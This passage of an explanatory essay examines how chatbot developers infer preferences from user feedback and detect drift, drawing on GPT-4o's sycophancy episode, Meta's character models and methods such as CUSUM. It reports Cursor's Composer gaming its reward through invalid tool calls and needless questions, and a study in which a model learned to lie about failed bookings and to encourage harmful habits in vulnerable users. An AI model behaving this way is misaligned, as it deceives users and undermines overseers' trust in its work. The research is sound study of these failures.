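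The evidence that OpenAI's checks failed is stronger than the evidence that thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback caused the problem. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that removed the changes one at a time. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed the problem on giving too much weight to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily instead.

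### Cursor's five-hour cycle

Cursor can release a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours. In the test where Jackson and colleagues saw more edits persist and fewer users complain, response time also fell by 10.3%. Some users may have complained less because they waited less, and the published figures can't separate that effect from any improvement in the code.

The same training taught Composer to avoid negative rewards. To read a file or run a command, the model has to issue a *tool call*, an instruction in a set format. Cursor originally discarded every example with an invalid tool call. Composer then learned to issue invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail, because a discarded example could not earn a negative reward. The engineers fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

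Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user a clarifying question, because code it had not written could not lower its reward. Good programmers ask questions when a request is ambiguous, so no single question looked like cheating. But nothing in the reward limited this behavior, and without a correction the share of requests that led to an edit would have fallen steeply. The engineers noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

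A measure such as edit persistence can improve while this happens. If 80 of 100 requests are easy and 20 are risky, and users keep 90% of the easy edits and 40% of the risky ones, they keep 80 of the 100 edits. If the model instead responds to 15 of the risky requests with questions, it makes only 85 edits, and users keep 74 of them. The persistence rate rises from 80% to 87%, although users keep six fewer edits. Cursor avoided being misled by also tracking how often the model made edits.

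### Meta's twelfth version

Nie and colleagues at Meta tested five user signals for the company's AI characters: continued conversations, the three emoji reactions described earlier, and written feedback. In a small study, the models that predicted continued conversations and thumbs-up reactions agreed well with the main reward model. But the team concluded that four biases made these signals unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

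- Users often skipped the thumbs-up when the character asked an early clarifying question and gave it to the final, concrete answer. The thumbs models therefore favored long answers over questions.
- Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common, so the models learned to reward flattery.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differed greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model could predict reactions by recognizing the use, without judging the answer.
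- The models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, and too little to the latest reply.

The delayed thumbs-up pushed Meta's models away from clarifying questions, while Cursor's reward pushed Composer toward asking too many. Both developers wanted the model to ask when a request was unclear, but neither reward depended on whether the request was clear.

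Meta pushed too hard on a learned reward when developing the twelfth version of its character model. It compares versions partly by *win rate*, the share of prompts for which a reward model prefers the new version's reply to the old one's. Successful versions usually had win rates of 50–65%. Version 12's rose to 70.7% on user traffic but fell to 43.7% on internal traffic. In a seven-day A/B test, engagement breadth, which measures how regularly people use the characters, rose by just 0.05%. Engagement depth, which measures how much those users engage, fell by 2.9%, whereas the previous version had raised it by 18.2%. Version 12 also used many more emojis, and Nie and colleagues adjusted their annotation guidelines and training data to reduce them. They now treat a win rate above 65%, or a wide gap between the two kinds of traffic, as a warning. The next three versions improved engagement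 again.

Nie and colleagues cite this failure as one reason for not optimizing directly for user signals, but it does not test those signals in isolation. They describe version 12 as overfitting to a reward model, and their main reward model learns from annotators, so the lesson also applies to comparisons by paid raters. The user signals would probably not have revealed the problem, because the scores from the continuing and thumbs-up models trended upward from version 7 to version 12 and were still rising when engagement fell.

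Meta kept those two models for *rejection sampling*. The chat model writes several replies to a logged message, the scoring models rank them, and the best reply becomes a training example if it scores high enough. This is a milder use than reinforcement learning, which can move the model step by step toward replies that nobody has rated, because rejection sampling can choose only among replies that an existing model already produces.

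Each release also changes the conversations used to train the next reward model. A Meta reward model trained on annotations up to September 2024 agreed with annotators 72.5% of the time on the latest batch in its training data and 57.2% on the next batch, from October. Better rewards may not be enough to stop a stylistic habit from spreading. When the team removed all emojis from the reward model's input, the chat model's average still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 emojis per reply over 120 training steps, because it imitated the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

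### Will users notice?

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training has a safeguard that simulations lack. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users have work to finish and are "less forgiving", so each attempt to game the reward amounts to a bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it makes the model better by definition. That is true, but whether the reward captures what users want is the question at issue. By their own account, monitoring caught the needless questions, and broken tool calls could spread because Cursor threw away the examples in which they occurred.

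User feedback discourages a trick only if enough users notice it before they give feedback. If a trick raises the average reward by g among users who don't notice and lowers it by c among those who do, training discourages the trick only when the share who notice is greater than g/(g + c). More than half of users must notice if the gain and the loss are equal, and more than a quarter if the loss is three times the gain.

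Programmers are well placed to meet this condition because they can see when code doesn't run, whatever the model says about it. But Cursor usually gets its feedback within an hour of an edit, and a security hole or a design that makes later work harder may stay hidden for much longer. The users in OpenAI's A/B test were using the model for their own purposes, but they had no such clear sign of failure, and on balance they approved of a model that OpenAI withdrew days later.

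Experiments in Naveed and Fain's *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) suggest why. They gave one language model four sets of instructions and tested how well each version stuck to correct answers when a user pushed back. The version told to put accuracy before agreement was right 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. About 400 people then discussed policy questions or revised emails with one of the versions. Participants rated the accurate version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Its feedback did not lead to detectably better emails, so they weren't clearly turning down better help. They had little chance to catch factual errors, since the discussions concerned matters of opinion. The sycophantic versions scored no higher than the ordinary model, which suggests that these users disliked being contradicted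 more than they enjoyed extra flattery.

People may still choose a sycophantic AI when they can compare it with others. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI and then picked one to continue with. The sycophantic AI received 54.6% of the choices, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They had noticed a difference between the three AIs, which a log of their choices would record as a preference.

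*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the AI might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming a user's belief that strangers were persecuting them. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations were severe cases. But in a separate collection of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for such distortion received a thumbs-up more often than average.

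Sharma and colleagues also found conversations in which the harm seemed to have occurred. In about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories or other false beliefs that the AI had validated, and most still held them when the conversation ended. In about 50 others, users had sent personal messages that the AI drafted, and many soon regretted it. Both groups had received bad help, but only the second had seen it go wrong, when the recipient reacted. If a user had given the draft a thumbs-up when it appeared, the log would still record it as approval. The conversations leave out regret that users felt later or expressed only to other people, so they can't be used to estimate how common regret is.

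Some users notice sycophancy and object to it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online posts in which people complain that ChatGPT's praise has become meaningless, or that they lost confidence in their own work when they realized the praise was empty. Other posters welcome the validation and credit it with helping their mental health. People who never noticed would have had nothing to post about, so the collection can't show what share of users notice. The metrics OpenAI used to decide on the GPT-4o launch were favorable, but written complaints may have helped to end the episode quickly, since OpenAI thanked everyone who had "spoken up".

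### When the preference itself changes

In the cases so far, people's preferences stayed the same while the relationship between those preferences and the traces changed. A chatbot can also change what its users want. In the earlier notation, this changes s, the share of people who are satisfied, but not p, the chance that a satisfied person leaves a trace. It doesn't count as drift, and a reference measurement would not show it as an error. A company that surveyed every user and got honest answers would find that they really were satisfied.

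*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this problem. The usual model of a decision problem has one reward function, which scores every action. The paper's model has a family of them, R_θ, where θ now stands for the person's state of mind, which the system's actions can change. In one example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories. The first time scores −100 because Bob doesn't want them, but it makes him want them, so each later time scores +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's satisfaction at each moment over three or more steps will convert him.

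Shortening the system's planning horizon would protect Bob but not everyone. In another example, clickbait pleases a user now but makes them distrust all later recommendations. A system that looks only one step ahead shows the clickbait, while one that plans further ahead avoids it. Carroll and colleagues then compare eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count.

| Whose evaluation counts | What can go wrong |
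|---|---|
| The person at each moment | It often pays to change the person, as with Bob |
| The person at the end | Any influence that ends in approval counts as success |
| The person at the start | Early preferences become locked in, even if the person would have outgrown them |
| The person as they would have become without the system | The system can't help anyone improve on that path, and some influence still pays |
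| The person at each moment, if the system leaves the natural path of their preferences unchanged | The system may be able to do almost nothing |
| The person now, ignoring all later effects | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| An idealized person whose preferences the designers consider correct | Somebody has to decide which preferences those are |
| Every version the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as without the system | Doing nothing may be the only option left |

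Chatbot training resembles the second row, in their view, because people rate an answer after reading it, when it may already have persuaded them. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time resemble the first. The table's examples are simplified, with rewards chosen to make a point, so they show that an incentive to influence people can exist, but not how strong it is in any product.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model would learn to act on such incentives in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. In one setting, the model tried to book a trip with a tool that always returned an error. Users could not see the error and reacted badly when told about it, so the model learned to say that the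 booking had succeeded or to talk them out of the trip. In another setting, users sought support for harmful habits such as drug use, and the model learned to encourage those habits.

When only 2% of the simulated users rewarded encouragement, the model learned to encourage them and to advise everyone else responsibly. This makes it less likely that users will expose the manipulation, because the 98% who would have objected never saw it. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety training improved those scores but had little effect on the harmful behavior. However, the experiment made targeting easy, because another language model played the users and the researchers had written hints of gullibility into the descriptions of the vulnerable ones. Real vulnerability may be harder to recognize from text, though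 today's models are far better at reading people than the one in this experiment.

Later work has measured changes in real people. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a main trial in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. The researchers had altered the model's internal calculations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", a style marked by humor, simulated emotion and personal disclosures. On a 100-point scale, people found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the reserved ones in the first session, and 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet sadness at the end of conversations was about 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and grew faster over the month. People rated the two kinds equally helpful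 throughout.

How much people like something and how much they want more of it can therefore diverge within a month. A week-long A/B test like Meta's would measure the appeal of a warm personality near its peak. After that, a developer who treats continued use as a sign of liking could become increasingly wrong about the same people, even if the product stayed the same. The participants had agreed to show up every weekday, so the trial doesn't show how often they would have returned by choice.

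Developers can wrongly attribute a change over time to a particular feature. *Tailored to you* (2026), a Google DeepMind study, had 992 people ask chatbots for advice on five consecutive days. Some chatbots remembered earlier conversations, some had the user's answers to a survey, and some had no personal information. Several aspects of how people dealt with the chatbots changed over the five days, mainly because of repeated use rather than personalization. Without the chatbots that had no personal information for comparison, the researchers could easily have attributed these changes to the memory feature.

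*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) points out that when people repeatedly choose the same kind of content, they may be showing a preference they always had, the effect of what they saw before, or both. With chatbots, a user's next question may partly reflect the last answer. A developer who treats a thousand logged requests for reassurance as a thousand independent signs of demand may be counting the product's own effect.

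*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which limits how much a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. Where developers can't observe preferences directly, they could compare the choices a person makes in the same fixed situation at different times. The comparison needs a baseline, since people also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the system. A company could get one by giving some randomly chosen users a version that it has not trained on their feedback, and presenting the same choices to both groups every few months. The company would then know how much its training had shifted people's preferences, but it would still have to decide how much change to allow, and the limits would probably differ between a tutor and a companion app.

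## What an inferred preference can be checked against

The CDC's weekly figure exposed the errors of Google Flu Trends, but it was also a proxy, because it depends on how readily sick people see a doctor. Cook and colleagues cite figures of 61% for the spring wave of the 2009 pandemic and 43% for the autumn wave as evidence that sick people saw a doctor more readily in the spring. They describe the figures as shares of visits due to influenza-like illness, but nationally that share never reached 8%. The figures are more likely the shares of sick people who went to a doctor. If so, the same amount of illness produced about 1.4 times as many visits in spring as in autumn.

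A flawed reference can still reveal drift. Suppose that a share s of people have flu, that a sick person searches for it with probability p and sees a doctor with probability d, and that healthy people do neither. Then

search rate / visit rate = (s × p) / (s × d) = p/d

The amount of flu cancels out, so if the ratio changes, at least one of the two propensities has changed, but the ratio doesn't show which. If p had stayed the same in 2009 while d fell from 61% to 43%, the ratio would have risen by 42%, and anyone who assumed ILINet was accurate would have attributed the rise to a change in searching. The comparison also misses a change that moves p and d by the same factor, as a news scare might. Cook and colleagues therefore call for checks against laboratory-confirmed flu, though even those depend on who gets tested.

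ILINet worked as a reference because it was independent of search (adding a link to Google's results page doesn't cause doctor visits), came out every week, and was public. None of the main candidates for checking inferred preferences has all three properties.

| Candidate | Independent of the trace? | Regular? | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users' other choices | Rarely, since the same product shapes them | Yes | No |
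| Answers to direct questions | Partly | If the company keeps asking | Rarely |
| Judgments after a delay | Partly | Slow, with many gaps | Rarely |
| Later outcomes | Often | Only for tasks with a clear result | Sometimes |
| Verdicts by another AI model | Independent of users' habits, but the judge may share the chatbot's blind spots | Yes | Anyone who has the answers can produce them |

### Choices

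Economists have traditionally trusted what people choose over what they say. Under the principle of *revealed preference*, someone who picks A when B was available prefers A. Choices are plentiful, and people can't make them just to please an interviewer. But the traces in a chatbot's log are already choices, so a developer who checks whether users copy answers against whether they keep using the chatbot is comparing two behaviors that the same page shapes, much as OpenAI tested GPT-4o with the kind of ratings that had helped train it.

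Revealed preference also assumes that people choose well. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without that assumption. They write a person's behavior as

B = F(R)

The reward function R represents what the person wants. The *planner* F turns those wants into actions and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. The observer knows the person's behavior B perfectly, including what the person would do in every possible situation, and tries to work out R.

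Any reward function R fits any behavior B, because a planner could ignore R and always produce B. This is true even if the observer knows everything the person would do, so more observation can't help. The copying rate has a similar ambiguity, since it determines only the product of satisfaction and propensity.

The usual way to choose among too many explanations is Occam's razor, which favors the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. In any reasonable programming language, three absurd explanations are about as short as an explanation can be:

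- The person wants nothing and would act this way regardless.
- The person wants exactly what they do at every moment.
- The person wants the opposite of everything they do and always picks the worst option.

Each of these programs needs a description of the behavior and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter, because running its planner on its reward function has to reproduce the behavior. A sensible explanation must also specify which actions are mistakes and how bad they are, which probably makes it longer, though Armstrong and Mindermann don't prove this. They do prove that reversing both the reward function and the planner turns a sensible explanation into its opposite and adds almost nothing to its length. Simplicity therefore can't distinguish a user who copies answers they like from one who hates those answers and copies them by mistake every time.

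Their poker example is less extreme. Alice holds a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She calls, which fits two explanations. She may want the money and expect to win because her cards are strong, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

The result still allows preferences to be inferred from behavior plus some modest assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people constantly judge what others want and often agree, so they must share assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that, given a few such assumptions, the rest could be learned from data. A developer might assume that people want some things more than others, that they sometimes choose the worse option by mistake, and that they seldom do so when the difference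 is obvious and the stakes are high. These assumptions rule out all three absurd explanations. The developer can then use people's easy choices to learn what they want, and their hard choices to learn how they err. The third assumption is safe for a programmer who deletes code that crashes, but less safe for someone scrolling through videos at midnight.

A laboratory can detect a flu virus without knowing what the patient was trying to do. But any behavior used to check an inferred preference has to be interpreted, which requires an assumption about what the person was trying to do. Answering a survey is also behavior, and treating the answer as a preference assumes that people know what they want and say so.

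### A user with two minds

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, build a model on an explicit assumption of this kind. Their user has an impulsive "system 1" and a deliberate "system 2", and the model counts only system 2's preferences as the person's own. The user sees a series of items, such as posts or videos. When an item appeals to system 1, the user continues to the next one without thinking. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to leave. System 2 also decides whether to open the app, taking system 1's habits into account.

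The model has four parameters:

- *Moreishness*, m, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive system.
- *Span*, c, is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate system still has a use for another.
- *Value*, v, is the average benefit of an item while the deliberate system still has a use for it.
- W is what the user would have gained by doing something else in the time an item takes.

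On average, the deliberate system wants 1/(1 − c) items and gains v − W from each. After that, the impulsive system keeps the user for another m/(1 − m) items, each of which costs W. So

session length = 1/(1 − c) + m/(1 − m)

net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − c) − W × m/(1 − m)

If the net benefit would be negative, the user stays away and both are zero. The following examples use v = 3 and W = 1.

| Content | Moreishness | Span | Items per session | Net benefit |
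|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 6 |
| Very moreish | 0.90 | 0.80 | 14 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish still | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful for longer | 0 | 0.93 | 14 | 29 |

Two kinds of content produce sessions of 14 items, but one is worth 1 to the user and the other 29. A company that sees only session length can't tell them apart. If it makes content steadily more moreish, sessions get longer until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues compare to going "cold turkey". When moreishness is all that a company can change, sessions are longest exactly when the user's benefit reaches zero.

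The content that maximizes engagement may be more moreish than the content that maximizes benefit, or it may have a longer span and a lower value, like a long series of instructional videos where a short one would have been enough. The second difference can arise without an impulsive system. With no moreishness, a span of 0.9 and a value of 1.5, a session lasts ten items and is worth 5, so it is twice as long as the original session and worth half as much. A chatbot that spreads one solution over ten replies would have this effect.

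Engagement is a good proxy if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. Suppose moreishness never exceeds 0.1, value always lies within 0.1 of 3, and the most beneficial session lasts five items. Maximizing engagement then reduces the user's benefit by at most about 1.3 out of roughly 10. Moreishness isn't always bad, because content that tempts people may also be worth more to them.

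Surveys can show which situation a company is in. If users' satisfaction with a session eventually falls as sessions get longer, moreishness exceeds span. The company can also ask people how long they had wanted to stay. If they say that 9 of 14 items were unwanted, then m/(1 − m) is 9 and moreishness is 0.9. The company can then use a far smaller number of survey answers to interpret millions of session lengths.

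### Answers to direct questions

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether people say they want what an engagement-based system selects. In February 2023, they recruited 806 Twitter users and collected the first ten tweets the site's algorithm would have shown each user and the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. Participants saw the two sets mixed together and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one.

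Overall, users rated the algorithm's tweets slightly higher than those in the chronological set, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how much ratings typically vary). But they rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological ones. The algorithm's political tweets also expressed far more anger, by 0.75 standard deviations. Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm kept people on the site longer. Time spent therefore agreed weakly with stated preference for tweets in general but disagreed with it for political tweets, which a company would have missed if it checked only the overall average.

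The researchers also re-ranked each person's 20 or so tweets by these answers. The new top ten were less angry and less partisan, mainly because they included fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility toward the reader's own side fell, while hostility toward the other side stayed about the same. If people prefer a one-sided feed, their answers are accurate, though whether a company should provide one is a separate question. But the pool was small and the algorithm had picked about half of it, so it may have contained few civil tweets from the other side.

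Some choices match what people say much better than other choices do. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American users of X (formerly Twitter) in September and October 2024. They used a language model to label the values expressed in posts, such as caring or tradition, and compared these with the values participants said they held. The values in posts from accounts that participants followed had an average correlation of 0.30 with participants' stated values. The values that the algorithm amplified among those posts had a correlation of −0.15.

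The kind of engagement may explain the difference. Reposts correlated with stated values at 0.41 for Democrats and 0.28 for Republicans, and likes at 0.25 and 0.22. Replies correlated at −0.07 and 0.06, perhaps because people also reply to posts that annoy them. Yet X's algorithm can weight a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted like. The correlations come from only 961 actions by 149 people, and Epstein and colleagues caution that their explanation still needs a causal test. If the explanation is right, developers should be wary of treating a chatbot user's next message as approval, because people also write back to object.

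*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) looked at the same gap in 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight similar posts according to how much of each kind they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to reliable sources but didn't engage with them more.

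The study can't show how common this gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded the four people who didn't have one and set a low threshold for counting one. They counted a gap if a person engaged with a low-quality post and had given that kind of post one coin or none. An even split would have given each post 1.25 coins.

In interviews, the 20 participants also arranged posts into an ideal feed for an imaginary person, a task meant to reduce the temptation to make themselves look good. These feeds were 0.67 standard deviations less similar to a ranking by the posts' original engagement than random feeds were. They included about as much political variety as the engagement ranking, whereas Milli and colleagues found that people favored their own political side when asked about their own feeds. People may recommend more balanced news to others than they want for themselves, so the wording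 of a question can affect what it measures.

Another objection to direct questions is that few people answer them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DRIFT*, note that the people who do answer often hold extreme opinions. Looking for reactions in ordinary conversation reaches more people but has its own bias. Of 88,920 chatbot conversations labeled by an AI model, 12% contained signs of dissatisfaction and 5% signs of satisfaction. Satisfied users have less reason to say anything, so these figures don't show that unhappy users outnumbered happy ones.

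### Later judgments and outcomes

People usually rate an answer before they have used it. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen et al., 2026) proposes asking them again later and comparing the two ratings with what they did in between. Its browser extension, BITE, asks for a rating after conversations on topics such as travel, shopping or homework, then monitors the user's Gmail for a related message, such as a booking confirmation. An email counts as related if it is on the same topic and more than half of the distinct words across the email and the conversation appear in both. When BITE finds one, it shows the user the old conversation, asks for a new rating, and requests permission to share the browsing history from the time between.

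Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It recorded 182 conversations, and participants rated 71 of them a second time, on average 44 hours later. Trust fell in 32 cases and rose in 8. The average change was −0.38 points on a five-point scale (p = 0.045). Ratings of accuracy fell in 20 cases and rose in 3. These results are only suggestive, because there were eight participants and, of five tests, only the one for trust had a p-value below 0.05.

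The participants' reasons make the hint more believable. One confidently emailed colleagues about a workplace policy ChatGPT had described, then learned that the policy had been repealed. Another raised their ratings of an answer after consulting several papers. Both knew something at the second rating that they hadn't known at the first, and the browsing history can show where such information came from.

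A later judgment may be no better than the first. People may persuade themselves that they had doubts all along, and being asked again may suggest that something was wrong. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgment from hindsight. A comparison group that saw the old conversation again before using the answer would help separate the two. The extension also asks again only when a matching email arrives, so it misses advice that people follow without receiving such an email and advice they abandon.

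Checking an inferred preference against outcomes avoids some of these problems, because whether code runs or a recipe works doesn't depend on what the user thought of the answer. But outcomes also depend on the user's skill and luck, and many conversations have no outcome that anyone could record. A good outcome also may not be what the person wanted. A student who asks for help understanding a proof and receives a finished one may get full marks and still be disappointed.

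Every company can measure whether users return to its product. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, a return is better evidence than a long session, because the user's deliberate system decides whether to open the app. However, a return shows only that the user expects some benefit, so a user whose benefit has fallen from 10 to 1 still comes back.

### Verdicts by another AI model

An AI judge can grade every answer within seconds, and moving the copy button doesn't affect its verdict. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, September 2026) reported a serious weakness in such judges. The researchers took good answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant errors in them, for example by reversing cause and effect or deleting an essential detail. Another model then revised each flawed answer twice, once with a simulated user's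 comment about the error and once without. The researchers did the same with 1,000 real cases in which users had objected to an answer.

An AI checker that had seen the feedback determined whether each revision had dealt with it. A judge that had not seen the feedback then compared the two revisions. The table's last column covers only cases where the revision made with feedback fixed the problem and the other one did not.

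| Answers | Model that revised them | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the corrected answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Planted errors | Qwen3-8B, a small model | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations | Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations | Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, could also declare a tie, which counts as a miss. Random guessing among the three verdicts would be right a third of the time, so the judge did no better than chance on the larger model's revisions of real conversations.

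The results for real conversations are less reliable than those for planted errors because they depend on the AI checker. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the checker's agreement with human annotators was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for real conversations.

Judges did worst on errors they would have struggled to fix themselves. When Gemini 3 Flash judged the small model's revisions, it preferred the corrected answer 87.7% of the time if it could fix the error unaided, and 72.2% if it had needed the user's comment. A stronger judge helps. On the small model's revisions of planted errors, Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 80.9% of the time, compared with 67.6% for the small model judging its own work. But a company checking the strongest model in existence has no stronger judge to use.

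A poor reference can also make a useful trace look uninformative. Liu, Zhang and Choi found user feedback in conversations too noisy to help much, partly because a reward model scored answers regenerated from scratch above answers that used the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation was at fault. Their own judge often rated changes in style above corrections of substance.

The mistakes discussed so far would matter to anyone. Don-Yehiya and colleagues set aside feedback that reflected one person's wishes, such as when a user asks for a pasta recipe and then explains that it should be vegan. Their filter kept only 47.9% of the feedback in real conversations as relevant to everyone who might ask the same question. No judge, however capable, can work out the rest from the original request alone.

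### References outside the company

Because CDC published its figures, outsiders could measure Google's errors without Google's help. Companies generally don't publish their user surveys and ratings. The Twitter, X and BITE studies instead recruited users who installed a browser extension and shared their own records. Such a panel covers only volunteers, and it misses conversations in phone apps, which some of BITE's participants also used. Still, asking a panel of chatbot users about recent answers and publishing the results every week would be the closest equivalent to ILINet.

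## How drift can be detected

How a developer can detect drift depends on how much reference data they have. With a regular series, such as the CDC's, they can detect it with simple arithmetic. With a few hundred direct answers from users, they can test for a change of a chosen size. Without any reference data, they can find some causes of drift but can't rule drift out.

### Patterns in the errors

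A good model's errors should look like random noise, with no relation between one week and the next. Lazer and colleagues found two patterns in the errors of Google Flu Trends, both visible in the published data. One week's error predicted the next week's, and the size and direction of the errors varied with the time of year.

The direction of the errors was itself a warning of drift. Google's estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. The other eight weeks can divide those 100 into at most nine runs, so at least one run lasted 12 weeks or more. If each week's error were independent and equally likely to be high or low, the chance that 12 given weeks would all be too high is 1 in 4,096.

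To use the sizes of the errors as well, an analyst can calculate how strongly each error correlates with the one before:

ρ = Σ(e_t − ē)(e_{t−1} − ē) / Σ(e_t − ē)²

Here e_t is the error in week t and ē is the average error. A constant bias shows up in ē, and errors that build up and fade over several weeks show up in ρ. Averaging the errors for each month reveals any seasonal pattern.

These checks catch any lasting change in the gap between the estimate and the reference, but they don't identify its cause. A news scare, an outbreak of another virus and a change in how readily people see a doctor could all produce a long run of overestimates. Late reports can also produce one, so the analyst should wait until the official figures have settled. The checks miss a change that raises the trace and the reference together, because the gap stays the same.

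### A naive benchmark

Estimates with patterned errors may still be useful. An analyst can check by comparing them with a *naive benchmark*, a forecast that anyone could make without the trace. According to Lazer and colleagues, even three-week-old CDC data predicted the current level of flu better than Google's model did. They also built a simple projection from older CDC figures and the time of year, without using any search data. Its average error was 0.311, while that of Google's model was 0.486, or 56% higher.

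Comparing a model with a benchmark reveals drift only once the model stops beating the benchmark. If a model's average error doubled from 0.15 to 0.30, it would still be lower than the benchmark's 0.311. Average error can also undervalue a model that times the peak well, because a three-week-old figure always shows the peak three weeks late. Google's model did not have this advantage in 2012–13, when its peak was also three weeks late.

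For preferences, the naive forecast is the last survey result. If about 60% of users report being satisfied in each quarterly survey, a model that predicts satisfaction from copying has to come closer to the next result than a forecast of 60% does.

### An alarm that adds up small errors

Someone who looks at a chart of errors still has to decide when they have become worrying. The *cumulative sum* rule, or CUSUM, settles this in advance:

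S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + e(t) − k), with an alarm when S(t) > h

Here e(t) is the error in period t, minus its usual average and divided by its usual standard deviation. The sum S starts at zero. Each period, the analyst adds the new error and subtracts an allowance k, which tends to bring the sum back to zero when the errors are only ordinary noise. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

Suppose the model starts to overestimate by one standard deviation. Each period then adds 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 on average, and the sum takes about ten periods to reach 5. With some made-up noise, it might go like this:

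| Period | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error e | 0.6 | 1.9 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.9 | 1.7 | 0.3 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 |
| Sum S | 0.1 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.1 | 3.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.7 | 5.4 |

No single error reaches two standard deviations, yet the alarm goes off in the tenth period. A simpler rule that signals only when one error exceeds three standard deviations would take 44 periods on average to detect the same shift. It does about as well when the shift is very large.

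Google's average error before the 2012–13 season was 0.30 percentage points. If the errors were normally distributed, their standard deviation was about 0.38 points. A steady overestimate of that size would have been hard to notice in any one week, but CUSUM would have flagged it in about ten weeks, well within one winter. The analyst can catch underestimates, such as those of 2009, by running a second sum with the sign of the errors reversed.

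If the errors are independent and nothing has changed, this rule gives a false alarm about once in 930 periods, or 18 years of weekly data. Google's errors weren't independent. When one high error tends to follow another, false alarms come much sooner. The analyst can instead apply the rule to the part of each error that can't be predicted from the previous one, but this makes lasting shifts harder to detect. If successive errors correlate at 0.8, a shift of one standard deviation shrinks to a third of a standard deviation in the adjusted errors, and the average wait for an alarm grows from ten weeks to about 85.

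CUSUM works best for small, lasting drift. It can miss a brief drift that ends before the sum reaches h, as well as any drift that was already under way when the analyst measured the usual errors. Detection time also depends on how often new reference data arrive. Drift that takes ten periods to detect takes ten weeks with CDC's weekly figures but two and a half years with a quarterly survey.

### Asking a random sample of users

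A developer who has no regular reference can create a small one by asking randomly chosen users whether a recent answer satisfied them. The number of replies needed to detect a change from a known baseline p₀ to p₁ is about

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real change. Detecting a fall in satisfaction from 60% to 50% takes about 190 replies. Detecting a fall to 55% takes about 760, because halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of replies needed. These figures treat the 60% as exact. If it comes from an earlier survey of the same size, each survey needs about 390 replies to detect the ten-point fall.

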